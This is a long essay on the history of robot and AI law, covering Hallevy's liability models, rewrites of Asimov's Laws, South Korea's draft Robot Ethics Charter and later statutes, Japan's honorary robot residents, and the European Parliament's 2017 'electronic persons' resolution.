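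The argument depends on what knowledge means. *The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto*, a sceptical reply, treats consciousness as a precondition for criminal responsibility and concludes that robots will lack it for the foreseeable future. Hallevy was more cautious than his critics sometimes allow. In the preface to a later book, he wrote that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines yet, but that unless the law changes its basic definitions, "this odd consequence is inevitable". The third model can therefore be read as both a proposal and a warning about those definitions.

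Hallevy's account of a real accident shows how fiction can distort the facts of a case. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old worker, died at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, while checking a faulty robot. IFLScience's *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago* reports that he climbed over a safety fence and apparently switched the robot on by accident. In Hallevy's version, which is quoted in an essay republished in Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People*, the robot mistook him for a threat to its mission and calculated how best to remove him. Industrial arms of that period repeated programmed movements and could not recognise a threat. A prosecutor who believed Hallevy's version would look for a guilty robot instead of asking about the fence, the switch and the employer's safety training.

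A better test of the models came in 2014, when a Swiss-based art group gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper a weekly budget in bitcoin. It bought random items from an illegal online marketplace, including a packet of ecstasy pills, and had them posted to a gallery in St Gallen. The police seized the exhibits, but the prosecutor brought no charges. Under the first model, the artists would be liable only if they had wanted the drugs. Under the second, they might be liable anyway, because anyone who shops at random on such a site can expect to receive some. The program would not be liable under the third, because a random choice has no aim. Convicting it would also have added nothing to the power the police already had to seize it.

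Later scholars have divided over Hallevy's third model. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, sorts the field into expansionists, moderates and sceptics, and labels Hallevy the AI "Believer". Persaud (2019) proposed a three-part test for the guilt of machines that create other AI beings without human help. The paper, *Protecting Against Ultron*, is named after the robot villain of a Marvel film, and its premise was closer to the film than to the AI research of the time. On the sceptical side, *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024) considers new offences that would punish people for creating a danger, and then recommends regulation. Morales (2025), in *When Machines Break The Law*, revives the expansionist case, arguing that exempting AI would leave power that no one answers for. Morales draws on a philosophical theory that divides responsibility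 for a harm among its causes. But the people who contribute to a harm can already be held responsible for their shares, and it is unclear how a machine with no money could bear its own.

### The debate in China

Chinese scholars took up the same questions in earnest in 2017. Yuan Zeng argued that year that AI should have legal personality because it acts independently, but that this personality should be limited because AI can bear only some of the consequences of its acts. He wanted courts to be able to look behind the machine to the people responsible, as they sometimes look behind a company to its owners. By contrast, Wu Handong, a specialist in intellectual property, argued that robots remain under the control of people or organisations and so don't qualify as independent legal subjects. In 2018 Guo Shaofei argued for "electronic persons", a label the European Parliament had used a year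 earlier.

In criminal law, Liu Xianquan argued that the people behind a robot are responsible when it acts within its program, but that a future "strong" AI that acted outside its program by its own will could be a criminal. Courts could order the deletion of its data, changes to its program or its permanent destruction. The scheme is close to Hallevy's. Liu Yanhong, also a criminal lawyer, attacked much of this literature in 2019 as anti-intellectual and full of pseudo-problems. Liu Xianquan's distinction is also hard to apply to systems that learn from data. No programmer specified in advance what they may do, so almost anything they do could count as inside or outside the program.

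### Rewriting the Three Laws

In 1993 and 1994, Roger Clarke, an Australian information technology consultant, used Asimov's stories to test whether any set of rules could reliably control a machine that acts partly by itself. He found gaps in Asimov's Laws of Robotics. For example, they do not require a robot to do the job it was built for, or stop it from building another robot that is not bound by them. He drafted additional laws to fill such gaps, but still concluded that rules of this kind could not reliably constrain robots.

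Scholars next shifted the duty to obey from robots to humans. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, objected that the Laws are a plot device, that no engineer knows how to build them into a machine, and that armies fund much robotics research and want some robots to be able to kill. He thought the ethics of the people behind the machines mattered more. The same year, Murphy and Woods, in *Beyond Asimov*, rewrote the First Law as a duty on humans not to deploy a robot unless the people and machine, as a system, meet the highest legal and professional standards.

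In September 2010 two British research councils brought engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists together at a retreat, where they drew up five rules. EPSRC's *Principles of robotics* explains that the public knows little about real robots and gets many of its ideas about them from science fiction. It rejects Asimov's Laws for practical reasons: a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm, and the Laws address robots as if they were people, although the law applies to the people who design and use them.

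Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Under the first British principle, people should not design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security. The drafters used Asimov's Laws as a counterexample. They placed the duty on the designer, whom a court can fine, and dropped the clause about inaction, since no designer could comply with it. The words "solely or primarily" allow a kitchen robot to hold a knife, and the exception openly allows military robots, which Asimov's wording would forbid. The principles are only guidance, but the fifth would have helped the woman whom the grocer's robot knocked down, because it asks that people be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

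Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, extended the idea from robots to software. In 2017 he published three laws of his own, all of them duties of companies that use algorithms. The companies must act in their customers' interests, as doctors and lawyers do. They also have duties to people who are not their customers. And they must not commit "algorithmic nuisance", which means pushing the costs of automated decisions onto others, as a factory does with smoke. Balkin also warned against the "homunculus fallacy", the belief that a little person inside the program makes it act. His laws would cover a lender whose software scores loan applications, though Asimov's engineers would not have called that software a robot.

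Frank Pasquale published four "new laws of robotics" in a 2020 book, and Brooklyn Law Notes' *The New Laws* contrasts them with Asimov's "old laws". Under Pasquale's laws, AI should complement professionals and not replace them, should not counterfeit humanity, should not intensify arms races, and should always indicate who created, controls and owns it. The last rule resembles the fifth British principle, and a legislator could enact it now. The first is a policy on jobs and is much harder to turn into a legal duty, because a hospital that buys a machine to read scans may be both complementing and replacing its professionals.

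### Robots without bodies

In 2016, Neil Richards, a lawyer, and William Smart, a roboticist, coined the term "android fallacy" for the tendency to think of robots as people. They argued that a robot is a tool however human it looks, and that the law should focus on what it does, not its appearance. Otherwise, two machines that do the same thing might fall under different rules because one of them looks human.

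Many legal scholars have pictured the robot as a separate object with a body, even where the body hardly matters. Ryan Calo, one of the best-known writers on robot law, defined robots in the fullest sense as physical objects. R. George Wright assumed a body when he discussed constitutional rights for advanced robots. Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder, writing on criminal guilt, expected humanoid robots and smart vehicles to dominate the discussion. There are exceptions, such as Susan Morse, who counts the tax program TurboTax as a robot. Scholars of accident law have a simple reason to think about bodies, since physical machines can injure people. The fiction of Čapek and Asimov is a more plausible source of the assumption in constitutional law, where the questions don't depend on a robot having a body.

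Software agents, which carry out tasks online for a user with little direction, test both criticisms. The android fallacy is easier to commit with them, even though they have no faces, because they write fluent prose in the first person and give reasons for what they do. Suppose the grocer's ordering software explains that it bought the overpriced wheels because it wanted to avoid a shortage. The explanation may help to show what went wrong, but a court can apply the law of agency without deciding whether the software wanted anything. Richards and Smart's remedy of treating the software as a tool fits less well, because it puts the whole loss on the grocer for a choice he didn't make and perhaps couldn't have predicted.

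Software's lack of a body causes more trouble for the idea of a robot person. A hundred copies of one model may be ordering stock for a hundred shops, on computers rented from a cloud company, under instructions written partly by the developer and partly by each shopkeeper. A court that wanted to hold "the robot" responsible would first have to choose among the copy, the model and the account. Hallevy's punishments have the same problem, because deleting one copy leaves ninety-nine running, and deleting the model punishes ninety-nine shops that did nothing wrong. Personhood is still possible, since companies have no bodies either and the law identifies them by an entry in a register, as the Russian draft of 2016 would have done for its robot-agents. But the register would have to define what counts as one robot, because nothing in the software does.

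Recent proposals mostly avoid the question of what the machine is. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) compares products, animals, slaves and electronic persons as legal models for AI, and prefers the law of agency. *Legal Personhood of AI* (Mejia, 2025) doubts that treating AI as a tool or a product is enough. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would nonetheless class AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*).

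Lehman-Wilzig's comparison to dangerous animals has also returned. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the law could sort AI agents by how domesticated or dangerous they are, from a Pomeranian through a pit bull and a fox to a wolf. Under traditional common law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does even if he was careful, while a dog's owner is liable if he knew that the dog was dangerous. Animals are a better comparison for software agents than androids are, because a dog chooses its own actions and nobody would sue it. The comparison fits less well when a developer's update changes an agent's behavior overnight without its user doing anything.

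## South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter and Japan's robot residents

Science fiction influenced the law in South Korea and Japan much less than foreign newspapers suggested. In March 2007 South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy announced that it was writing a Robot Ethics Charter. The government considered adopting Asimov's Laws, which two British research councils rejected as a basis for regulation three years later. Japan's industry ministry published safety guidelines for robots in 2007, and Japanese towns were issuing residence papers to robots, one of them a cartoon character.

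### How the Three Laws got into the news

Park Hye-young, an official on the ministry's robot team, thought only that the guidelines "could reflect" Asimov's Three Laws, according to BBC News' *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007). The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* went further, calling the charter "likely to be modeled" on Asimov. In May, Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) predicted that it would "likely follow" the Laws, although the official in that report, Shim Hak-bong, spoke only of seeking a national consensus and setting limits for developers. *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007), an item in the journal Industrial Robot with the same quotations, omitted "likely" from the prediction.

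Another error made the Korean draft sound stranger than it was. The BBC article ended with a line from a separate European project, which described robots as the first "alien intelligence" humanity would meet. SFScope's *Robot Ethics Charter Expected* (2007) reprinted the line as part of the Korean draft.

Accounts of the drafting team also differ. The BBC described five experts, including futurists and a science fiction writer. Reuters counted twelve scientists, doctors and psychologists, and Dawn's *S. Korea on way to becoming full-fledged robot producer* named their head as Kim Dae-won, a professor at Myongji University. A 2011 article by Joo Il-yeob, a Korean professor of security studies, confirms Kim's role by citing a report on the charter that he wrote for a task force at Myongji, but it does not give the task force's size. Twelve is the better-supported figure for the team that Kim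 led, and the five may have been an earlier or smaller group. Nobody named the science fiction writer, and the later lists of professions do not include one. *I, Robot*, a post on the American law blog Dorf on Law, called a resemblance to Asimov "fitting enough" with such a writer on the team, but the writer's presence is not evidence of what the team wrote.

The ministry expected to need the charter soon, as the government predicted a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020 and routine surgery by robots by 2018. Park worried that some people would treat androids as their wives. The French lawyers' newsletter Lexing (2014) repeated the household forecast seven years later. Many Korean homes got robot vacuum cleaners, but hardly any got the thinking companion that Park had in mind. This was the flying car fallacy that De Cooman and Petit later described, although the forecast came from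 government planners, not a film.

### The draft beside Asimov's Laws

*Development Plan of Safety Management on Intelligent Robot* (Joo, 2011) sets out the draft charter, which has seven chapters of about one sentence each. The table compares the draft with the Three Laws.

| Three Laws (1942) | Draft charter (2007) |
|---|---|
| A robot may not injure a human being. | Robots must not hurt humans (chapter 4). |
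| A robot may not let a human being come to harm by doing nothing. | No counterpart. |
| A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. | Chapter 4 describes robots as friends, helpers and partners that obey human orders. It states no exception. |
| A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first two Laws. | No duty on the robot. Users must respect robots as friends and may not abuse or illegally modify them (chapter 6). |
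| No duties for makers. | Makers must build robots that protect human dignity, and must see to recycling and data protection (chapter 5). |

The charter resembles Asimov mainly in chapter 4, which combines obedience with a ban on hurting people. Together with Park's remark, this makes some borrowing probable, but the charter lacks the exceptions and ranking of Asimov's Laws, which would settle the matter. Even without them, the ban on hurting people would presumably take precedence if a user ordered a robot to hit a burglar, because obedience is only part of the charter's description of what a robot is. The charter also omits Asimov's clause about inaction, as do the British principles of 2010.

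Other parts owe more to the general idea of robots as companions than to Asimov. Chapter 2 says humans and robots must uphold the dignity of each other's life. A court could not apply this to robots, since a robot has no life to protect. Some Korean engineers took the idea seriously. Jong-Hwan Kim, a leading roboticist quoted in The Independent's *Bill of Rights for abused robots*, expected robots to have motivation and emotion and argued that people should therefore not abuse them. Joo thought that the draft neglected the robots' side and wanted Koreans to consider giving future robots rights to life and property and making them subject to criminal punishment.

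Joo's article also lists fictional dangers alongside real ones. One table reports civilians killed by American drones in Pakistan and armed ground robots withdrawn from Iraq after a fault made their guns point in random directions. It also includes the T-600 from the fourth *Terminator* film, with its rate of fire, and presents *RoboCop* and *I, Robot* as forecasts of life under machines. Elsewhere Joo counts eleven workers killed by industrial robots in South Korea between 2002 and 2009. In the cases Joo describes, the workers had typically stepped within a robot's reach to free a stuck part or check a fault, without adequate safeguards. The charter's chapter on robot makers does not mention guards, emergency stops or power switches.

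Separately, from 2006 the ministry developed national standards for service robots, covering dangers such as electric shock, sharp edges and gaps that could trap a child's fingers. In 2010 its standards agency grouped requirements of this kind under Asimov's Three Laws. It put safe speeds and the absence of sharp edges under the First Law, emergency stops under the Second, and resistance to drops and hackers under the Third. Several of the standards were already in place, so the agency was using the Laws to classify them.

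The charter missed its deadlines. Reuters expected it online in June 2007 and later in primary school textbooks, and Dawn expected it by the end of the year. In 2008 the ministry, by then renamed, held a workshop on robot ethics in Seoul. The participants could not agree on whether a robot is merely a machine or a new species, or on how far to treat it as a moral being. They concluded that research and public agreement had to come first, and the government postponed the charter to the medium or long term. *The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020) lists South Korea's seven charters on AI ethics, and the first is still the "Draft" of March 2007. Researchers proposed a revised version in 2018, but there is no record of the government adopting either text.

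### What the statutes kept

The law that did pass was meant to promote the robot industry. In *Intelligent Service Robots*, a study for the industry's association, the lawyer Lee had called for a special act to promote service robots and for the removal of rules that held the industry back. The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) provided for five-year plans, investment companies and "robotlands", exhibition parks that may charge for entry.

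The act also gave the charter a legal basis. Under Article 18, the government "may enact" a charter, and Article 5 requires every five-year plan to cover its practice. Article 2 defines the charter as a code of conduct for the people who develop, manufacture and use robots. Because this definition leaves out robots, the draft's chapter closest to Asimov no longer fits. Under the same article, the charter is meant to prevent harm "such as destruction of social order". That sounds like the plot of *R.U.R.*, though no drafter is on record as having had a story in mind.

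These provisions have survived several revisions, and Article 18 remains in the October 2025 version (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2025). The accompanying decree has one article on the charter's content and another on a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024). The government's planners have had other priorities, and the law firm Hwawoo (2024) lists the main tasks of the fourth five-year plan as competitiveness, a wider market, a robot-friendly environment and support across ministries.

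In July 2017 Park Young-sun, a member of the National Assembly, introduced a Robot Basic Act. It would have required the state to prepare policies on compensation for harm caused by robots and on a new legal status for them, such as that of an electronic person with certain rights and duties. The bill would not itself have made any robot a person. The European Parliament had used the same term in a resolution five months earlier, so that resolution is a more likely source than a novel. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2020. Jang (2018), a study for the state's legislation research institute, found that Korean law still concentrated on developing and spreading the technology and had hardly begun to address its social effects.

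Later rules dealt with robots already on the street. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment bill for the Intelligent Robot Development and Distribution Promotion Act*, an amendment in force since November 2023 sets conditions for operating mobile robots outdoors. The act now has articles on safety certification and compulsory insurance for these robots. If the grocer's robot had knocked down the passer-by in Seoul, she would have sought compensation from the insurance, regardless of whether the robot was her friend.

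The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers software as well as robots. It defines AI by human abilities such as learning, reasoning and perception, and identifies "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, hiring, lending and transport. According to the article titles in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation (KLRI, 2025), the duties fall on business operators, who are responsible for high-impact systems, are expected to consider impact assessments and, in some cases, must appoint a representative in South Korea. Operators of high-impact systems must also provide for human supervision. This requirement is the nearest equivalent to Asimov's Second Law, but it binds the company rather than the machine, and the EU's AI Act is a closer model. Breaches of certain duties carry fines of up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), though the government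 promised a grace period of at least a year.

The act also allows the government to publish ethical principles for AI, as the 2008 act does for robots. That permission is all that remains of the charter project in binding law. No clause requires a robot to obey or protect itself, or gives it rights.

### Astro Boy's laws and Japan's guidelines

Japan had its own fictional robot laws. Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy* ran from 1952 to 1968 and tells of a robot boy whom a scientist builds to replace his dead son. Robots in this world live under a code of about ten rules:

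- They must serve humanity, and must not kill or injure humans.
- They must call their maker "father".
- They may make anything except money.
- They may not go abroad without permission.
- They may not change their sex, or their appearance or identity without permission.
- A robot built as an adult may not act as a child.
- They may not rebuild a robot that humans have scrapped.
- They must not damage human homes or tools.

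Tezuka's robot laws resemble those a country might impose on an unwelcome minority, whereas Asimov's are a safety system built into a robot's brain. Tezuka's laws control travel, identity papers and family relations, and robots can break them. In the *Astro Boy* story "The Blue Knight", a robot angered by such treatment fights for a separate robot nation.

In February 2004, participants at a robot conference in Fukuoka issued a World Robot Declaration. It predicts that next-generation robots will be partners that coexist with humans, will help people physically and psychologically, and will contribute to a safe and peaceful society. Like Asimov's Laws, the declaration has three parts, but nothing else in its wording points to Asimov. A manufacturer could not violate it because it contains no commands.

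Japan's industry ministry published its guidelines for next-generation robots in July 2007. Foreign reporters compared the draft with Asimov's Laws and made fun of its bureaucratic definition of risk as a combination of how often a danger occurs and how serious it is, which is ordinary safety engineering. Under the guidelines, manufacturers, sellers and users are meant to identify hazards, estimate the risk of each, and reduce it first through design, then through protective devices and finally through warnings and instructions. The robot has no duties and does not have to be programmed with a moral rule. Asimov was an ornament in this report's terms, added by foreign journalists rather than the ministry.

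Japan later took a large part in writing ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, published in 2014. One of the first machines certified against its draft was HAL, a motorised suit that helps people walk. Its maker, Cyberdyne, shares its name with the company that builds the murderous machines in the *Terminator* films, but took the name from "cybernics", its field of research. The coincidence shows that a resemblance to fiction can be weak evidence of influence.

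### Residence papers for robots

The city of Niiza, near Tokyo, where Tezuka's company has a studio, registered Astro Boy as a special resident on 7 April 2003, his fictional birthday. In November 2010 the mayor of Nanto, in Toyama Prefecture, gave a family registration to Paro, a robot seal that calms patients with dementia. The document listed Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, as its father. This matches Tezuka's rule about makers, but Japanese family registrations have a place for the father's name anyway. In November 2017 Tokyo's Shibuya ward gave a special residence certificate to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot presented as a seven-year-old boy, which talked with residents through the messaging app Line.

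In July 2006, eight months before it announced its charter, the Korean ministry made a similar gesture by issuing the country's first "robot registration certificate" to Robot Taekwon V, the giant hero of a 1976 animated film.

All of these registrations were honorary. Paro could not inherit from Shibata, and Shibuya Mirai could not vote or sign a lease and paid no tax. The registrations were also very different from the "electronic person" status in the European and Korean proposals, which was meant to make robots liable for damage. Courts in both South Korea and Japan have refused to accept AI as an inventor.

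Jennifer Robertson, an American anthropologist of Japan, objected to these gestures in "Human Rights vs. Robot Rights", a 2014 article, and in her later book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*. Only Japanese citizens can have a family registration, which excludes many people of Korean and Chinese descent who were born in Japan and have lived there all their lives. Robertson found it revealing that officials gave a robot seal a symbol of belonging that the law withheld from these residents. She also read Tezuka's laws as fitting robots into the Japanese family and its conventional roles, and doubted that robots designed this way would make society more equal.

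Foreign residents had made the same point before any robot was involved. In February 2003 a ward of Yokohama issued an honorary residence certificate to Tama-chan, a wild seal that had appeared in a local river. The ordinary residents' register then excluded foreigners living in Japan, some of whom put on seal whiskers and demonstrated for certificates of their own.

Part of this criticism no longer applies. Japan brought most foreign residents into the ordinary register in July 2012, so they could obtain a real certificate by the time Shibuya Mirai received its honorary one. Foreigners are still excluded from family registration. Robertson's main point is that officials can easily imagine a machine as a member of a Japanese family, but not a Korean neighbour whose grandparents arrived before the war. That point holds even if the honorary papers took nothing away from anybody and a mayor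 cannot change nationality law. Dorf on Law had raised a similar objection to the Korean charter, finding something "pathetic" in serious thought about the rights of hypothetical robots while animals that certainly suffer have almost no protection.

### Did friendly robots make for relaxed policy?

A common explanation of these episodes is that East Asian governments worry less about machines because East Asians grew up with Astro Boy, while Western audiences grew up with Frankenstein's creature and the Terminator. This explanation makes claims about both how people feel and what governments do.

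In a study published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested the stereotype that Japanese people are especially positive about robots. They gave a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots to 467 people from seven countries, including Japan, China, the United States, Germany and Mexico. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from universities and half from online communities for Sony's robot dog Aibo, whose members liked robots more than the others did, so the sample does not represent any country's population.

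In 2009, Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared attitudes to robots among staff at one American and one Japanese university. They used direct questions and a timed sorting task, which measures how quickly people link two ideas and makes it harder to give a merely polite answer. The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots, but in the sorting task both groups linked pleasant words more readily with humans than with robots, and weapons more readily with robots than with humans. The researchers concluded that history, economic structure and government policy probably explain Japan's use of robots better than attitudes do. University staff may not be typical of the public, but the study drew on them in both countries.

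Larger and more recent surveys give the claim some support, at least for AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked representative samples in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Only 16 percent of South Koreans were mainly concerned, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with half of Americans. Pew did not ask why. For decades, South Koreans have had fast internet and a government that promotes technology, and either could explain their answers without the influence of cartoons.

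Koreans have also heard frightening stories about robots, and their legislators can draw on the same films as American ones. Joo drew on *Terminator* and *RoboCop*. A student whom Reuters interviewed in 2007 supported the charter because films show a future destroyed by technology, and thought that ethical rules would reassure people. In 2022 The Asia Business Daily illustrated its article on military robots, *Active Development of Defense Robots, Efforts to Establish AI Ethics Standards*, with a still from *Terminator Genisys*.

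The second part of the claim is weaker, because governments in the region have made different choices. Japan's 2025 AI act promotes the technology and contains no penalties. South Korea, whose public was the least worried in Pew's survey, passed one of the world's first comprehensive AI laws, which includes fines. China has issued binding rules on chatbots and recommendation algorithms, and its highest court told judges in 2022 that AI may assist them but not decide for them.

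Japanese companies have also been cautious about household robots. Honda (2013), in *Engineering Ethics and Robot Ethics*, recounts how a Panasonic engineer explained why the company had been slow to sell a robot vacuum cleaner like the American Roomba. He insisted that Panasonic had the technology but could not guarantee complete safety, because the robot might, for example, bump into the household's Buddhist altar and knock over a candle. Honda, a philosopher, later argued in *From Engineering Ethics to Robot Ethics* (2022) that Japan had fallen behind other developed countries in robotics partly because it was late to examine the ethical problems of putting robots into everyday life. On that account, sixty years of *Astro Boy* had made Japan fond of robots, but the country still had no agreed rules on how much risk a household robot may carry.

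## The European Parliament and electronic persons, 2015 to 2026

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", liable in their own right for the damage they cause. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), a summary of the decision, gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The vote did not create a law, since normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Parliament can ask for a proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it explains why.

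Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots and AI in January 2015, chaired by Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg. In July 2016 she told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that RoboLaw, a Commission-funded research project, "laid the cornerstone", and that she had learned of it at a workshop in autumn 2014. She did not credit any story with starting the work.

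### From the draft to the vote

Delvaux's text, the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), appeared on 31 May 2016. In October, committee members proposed a long list of changes, the first 132 of which are in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016). The table traces five passages from the draft to the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the resolution as adopted. The letters refer to recitals, which come before the requests and give the reasons for them.

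| Passage | Draft, May 2016 | Amendments | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem, Čapek's robot | Opening recital | Two would delete it. One would add that people also "feared" such machines. | Unchanged (A) |
| AI that surpasses human intellect | Possible within a few decades, and a challenge to human control and perhaps survival | One would delete it, one would cut the words on control and survival, and Delvaux's would move it to the long term. | Possible in the long term, with nothing on control or survival (P) |
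| Asimov's Laws | Directed at designers, producers and operators until robots become self-aware, if ever | One would delete it. One would drop self-awareness and subject self-learning to the Laws. | Directed at the same people, including for self-learning robots (T) |
| Whether robots need a legal status | "More and more urgent" to decide | Delvaux's would delete these words. | Autonomy raises the question of a new legal category (AC) |
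| Electronic persons | Have "specific rights and obligations" | A compromise in January 2017 postponed the idea to the longer term. | An option "in the long run", with no mention of rights (paragraph 59) |

Two attempts to delete recital A failed. Deleting it would not have changed any of the resolution's requests. The recital also describes its four stories selectively, saying only that people "fantasised" about intelligent machines. In the classical myth, the sculptor Pygmalion falls in love with his statue and marries her after a goddess brings her to life, but the creatures in the other three stories turn on people. Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian member, proposed adding the word "feared", but the final text does not include it.

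In its recital on Asimov, Parliament held that his Laws address designers, producers and operators, "since those laws cannot be converted into machine code". The British principles of 2010 also placed the duties on people, but their drafters had first discarded Asimov's wording. Parliament kept the wording, even the clause on inaction, which no designer could comply with, and changed only who must obey it. Therese Comodini Cachia of Malta and Michał Boni of Poland also wanted to subject the self-learning of robots to the Laws, which would have come close to using Asimov as a template. Parliament adopted only their phrase about "built-in autonomy" and self-learning.

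No request in the resolution relies on that recital. The annexed code of conduct for engineers does forbid robots to harm humans, but that rule comes from medical ethics ("first, do no harm"), as do the code's principles of beneficence, autonomy and justice. The Parliament also did not check the reference to Asimov very carefully. The draft called his story "Runabout" and dated it 1943, and the final version corrects the title but keeps the wrong year.

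The sentence about human control over AI had sources other than fiction. *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study commissioned by the committee, linked it to the public warnings of Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2014 and 2015. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed ending the sentence after the words about human intellectual capacity. The final recital combines Voss's cut with Delvaux's change, which moved the prospect to the long term. It tells the Commission that machines may one day be cleverer than people but no longer explains why that might matter to a legislator. The members who proposed these changes gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether they thought the worry too close to a film plot or merely out of place in a text about compensation.

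Parliament also dropped Delvaux's concerns about jobs. Her draft had asked governments to seriously consider a basic income and would have made companies report how many smart robots they used and how much they saved in social security contributions.

### The gap in liability

Recitals Z to AI set out why Parliament thought robots needed new rules on compensation. It noted that some robots could learn from experience and take "quasi-independent" decisions. It defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control or influence, and called this ability "purely technological". The definition does not require consciousness, and members struck self-awareness out of the recital on Asimov during drafting. This counts against Yadav's view, in *Science Fiction as the Blueprint*, a 2024 brief for an Indian think tank, that Parliament asked for a legal status for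 robots because it assumed they might be sentient.

The argument from autonomy to a gap in the law runs as follows:

1. The more autonomous a robot is, the less it is a simple tool of its maker, owner or user.
2. The ordinary rules reach a person who could have foreseen and avoided what the robot did.
3. A robot that learns from its own experience behaves in ways that nobody can foresee.
4. When such a robot causes harm by its own decision, those rules will not identify who has to pay.

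The conclusion is too strong. Parliament conceded in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and strict liability does not depend on foresight. Unforeseeable behaviour therefore defeats a negligence claim but does not by itself defeat a strict liability claim.

Parliament had an answer in recital AH, which concerns the 1985 directive on defective products. The directive required the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, and Parliament was right that this would be hard with a learning machine. But it wrongly claimed that the directive covered only manufacturing defects. The directive treated a product as defective if it lacked the safety people were entitled to expect, which can include its design and warnings. Nevejans pointed out that a producer could be liable for deficient safety systems or for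 failing to warn customers about an autonomous robot's dangers. The gap was therefore narrower than Parliament described. It was largely a problem of proof, and making the robot a person would not supply the missing evidence.

The definition of autonomy was also weak. The RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a report on a seminar at Utrecht University, asks whether the Game of Life takes decisions too. In that program, cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules. Nevejans objected to the words "or influence" because an autonomous robot decides based on what its sensors pick up from outside.

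The change to the operative part's rule on robots that learn matters more than any of the recitals. In the draft, the greater a robot's ability to learn, the lower the responsibility of other parties, although its "teacher" would bear more responsibility after a long education. That would have left some responsibility unassigned, which an electronic person could have taken on. Paragraph 56 of the final text instead makes a robot's trainer more responsible as its ability to learn increases, and requires responsibility to lie with a human "at least at the present stage". This removed the main reason for having electronic persons, but Parliament still voted to study them.

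### Paragraph 59

In paragraph 59, Parliament asks the Commission to examine "all possible legal solutions" when it assesses the impact of a future law, and lists six. Producers or owners could have to insure certain robots, as motorists insure cars. A fund could pay where no insurance exists. Those who contribute to the fund or jointly take out insurance could have limited liability. The Commission would have to decide whether to have one general fund or one for each category of robot, and whether contributors pay once or throughout the robot's life. Each robot would have a number in an EU register, where anyone could look up its fund and the contributors. Finally, in the long run, "at least the most sophisticated" robots could become electronic persons, responsible for making good the damage they cause.

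The insurance, the fund and the register do not depend on making the robot a person. The draft connected them more closely to personhood, because its fund would not only compensate victims but also hold investments, donations and payments that the robot earned for its services. A robot that earns and invests money is a little like a small company. Members cut the part about the robot's finances, which left a fund only for compensating victims. They kept the words "not only", so the adopted clause is incomplete.

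The rules would have covered fewer machines than the word "AI" in the resolution suggests. A "smart robot" had to gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt its behaviour to its surroundings and not be alive, but it did not have to be able to learn. It also needed "at least a minor physical support", a slight relaxation of the draft, which required a physical support. This requirement probably excludes the grocer's ordering software and a program that scores loan applications, unless the computer on which they run counts as their body. Yet recital AG describes existing contract law as inadequate for machines that choose their partners and negotiate terms, which software can do without a body.

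The request closest to the later debate on controlling AI is in the annex's "licence for designers", under which designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" as far as reasonable design objectives allow. They should also make it possible to reconstruct a robot's decisions, and should not deploy a robot unless people can reverse what it does. Rabbi Loew could also switch off his Golem, but factory machines had emergency stops long before 2016, so the kill switch need not have come from fiction. The annex is only a model for the Commission to take into account, and Nevejans noted that the charter containing the licence had no legal force.

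### A care robot under three sets of rules

Suppose a nursing home buys a robot that lifts patients out of bed and adjusts its grip based on experience. After some months it grips an elderly woman too hard, cracks two of her ribs and breaks her glasses. The staff had maintained the robot and used it correctly, and the manufacturer cannot say which earlier lifts caused it to squeeze harder.

Under the law in 2017, her chances of compensation depended on where she lived. In many countries she would have had to show that the home was careless, for example through poor maintenance or wrong settings, the two causes that Nevejans gives for injuries by a healthcare robot. The home had made neither mistake. French public hospitals, however, had to compensate patients for equipment failures even without fault, a rule the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2011 in the case of a boy whom a faulty heated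 mattress had burned during an operation. She could also sue the manufacturer under the 1985 directive, but she would have to prove the defect, and the manufacturer could reply that the robot was sound when it left the factory and learned its grip afterwards.

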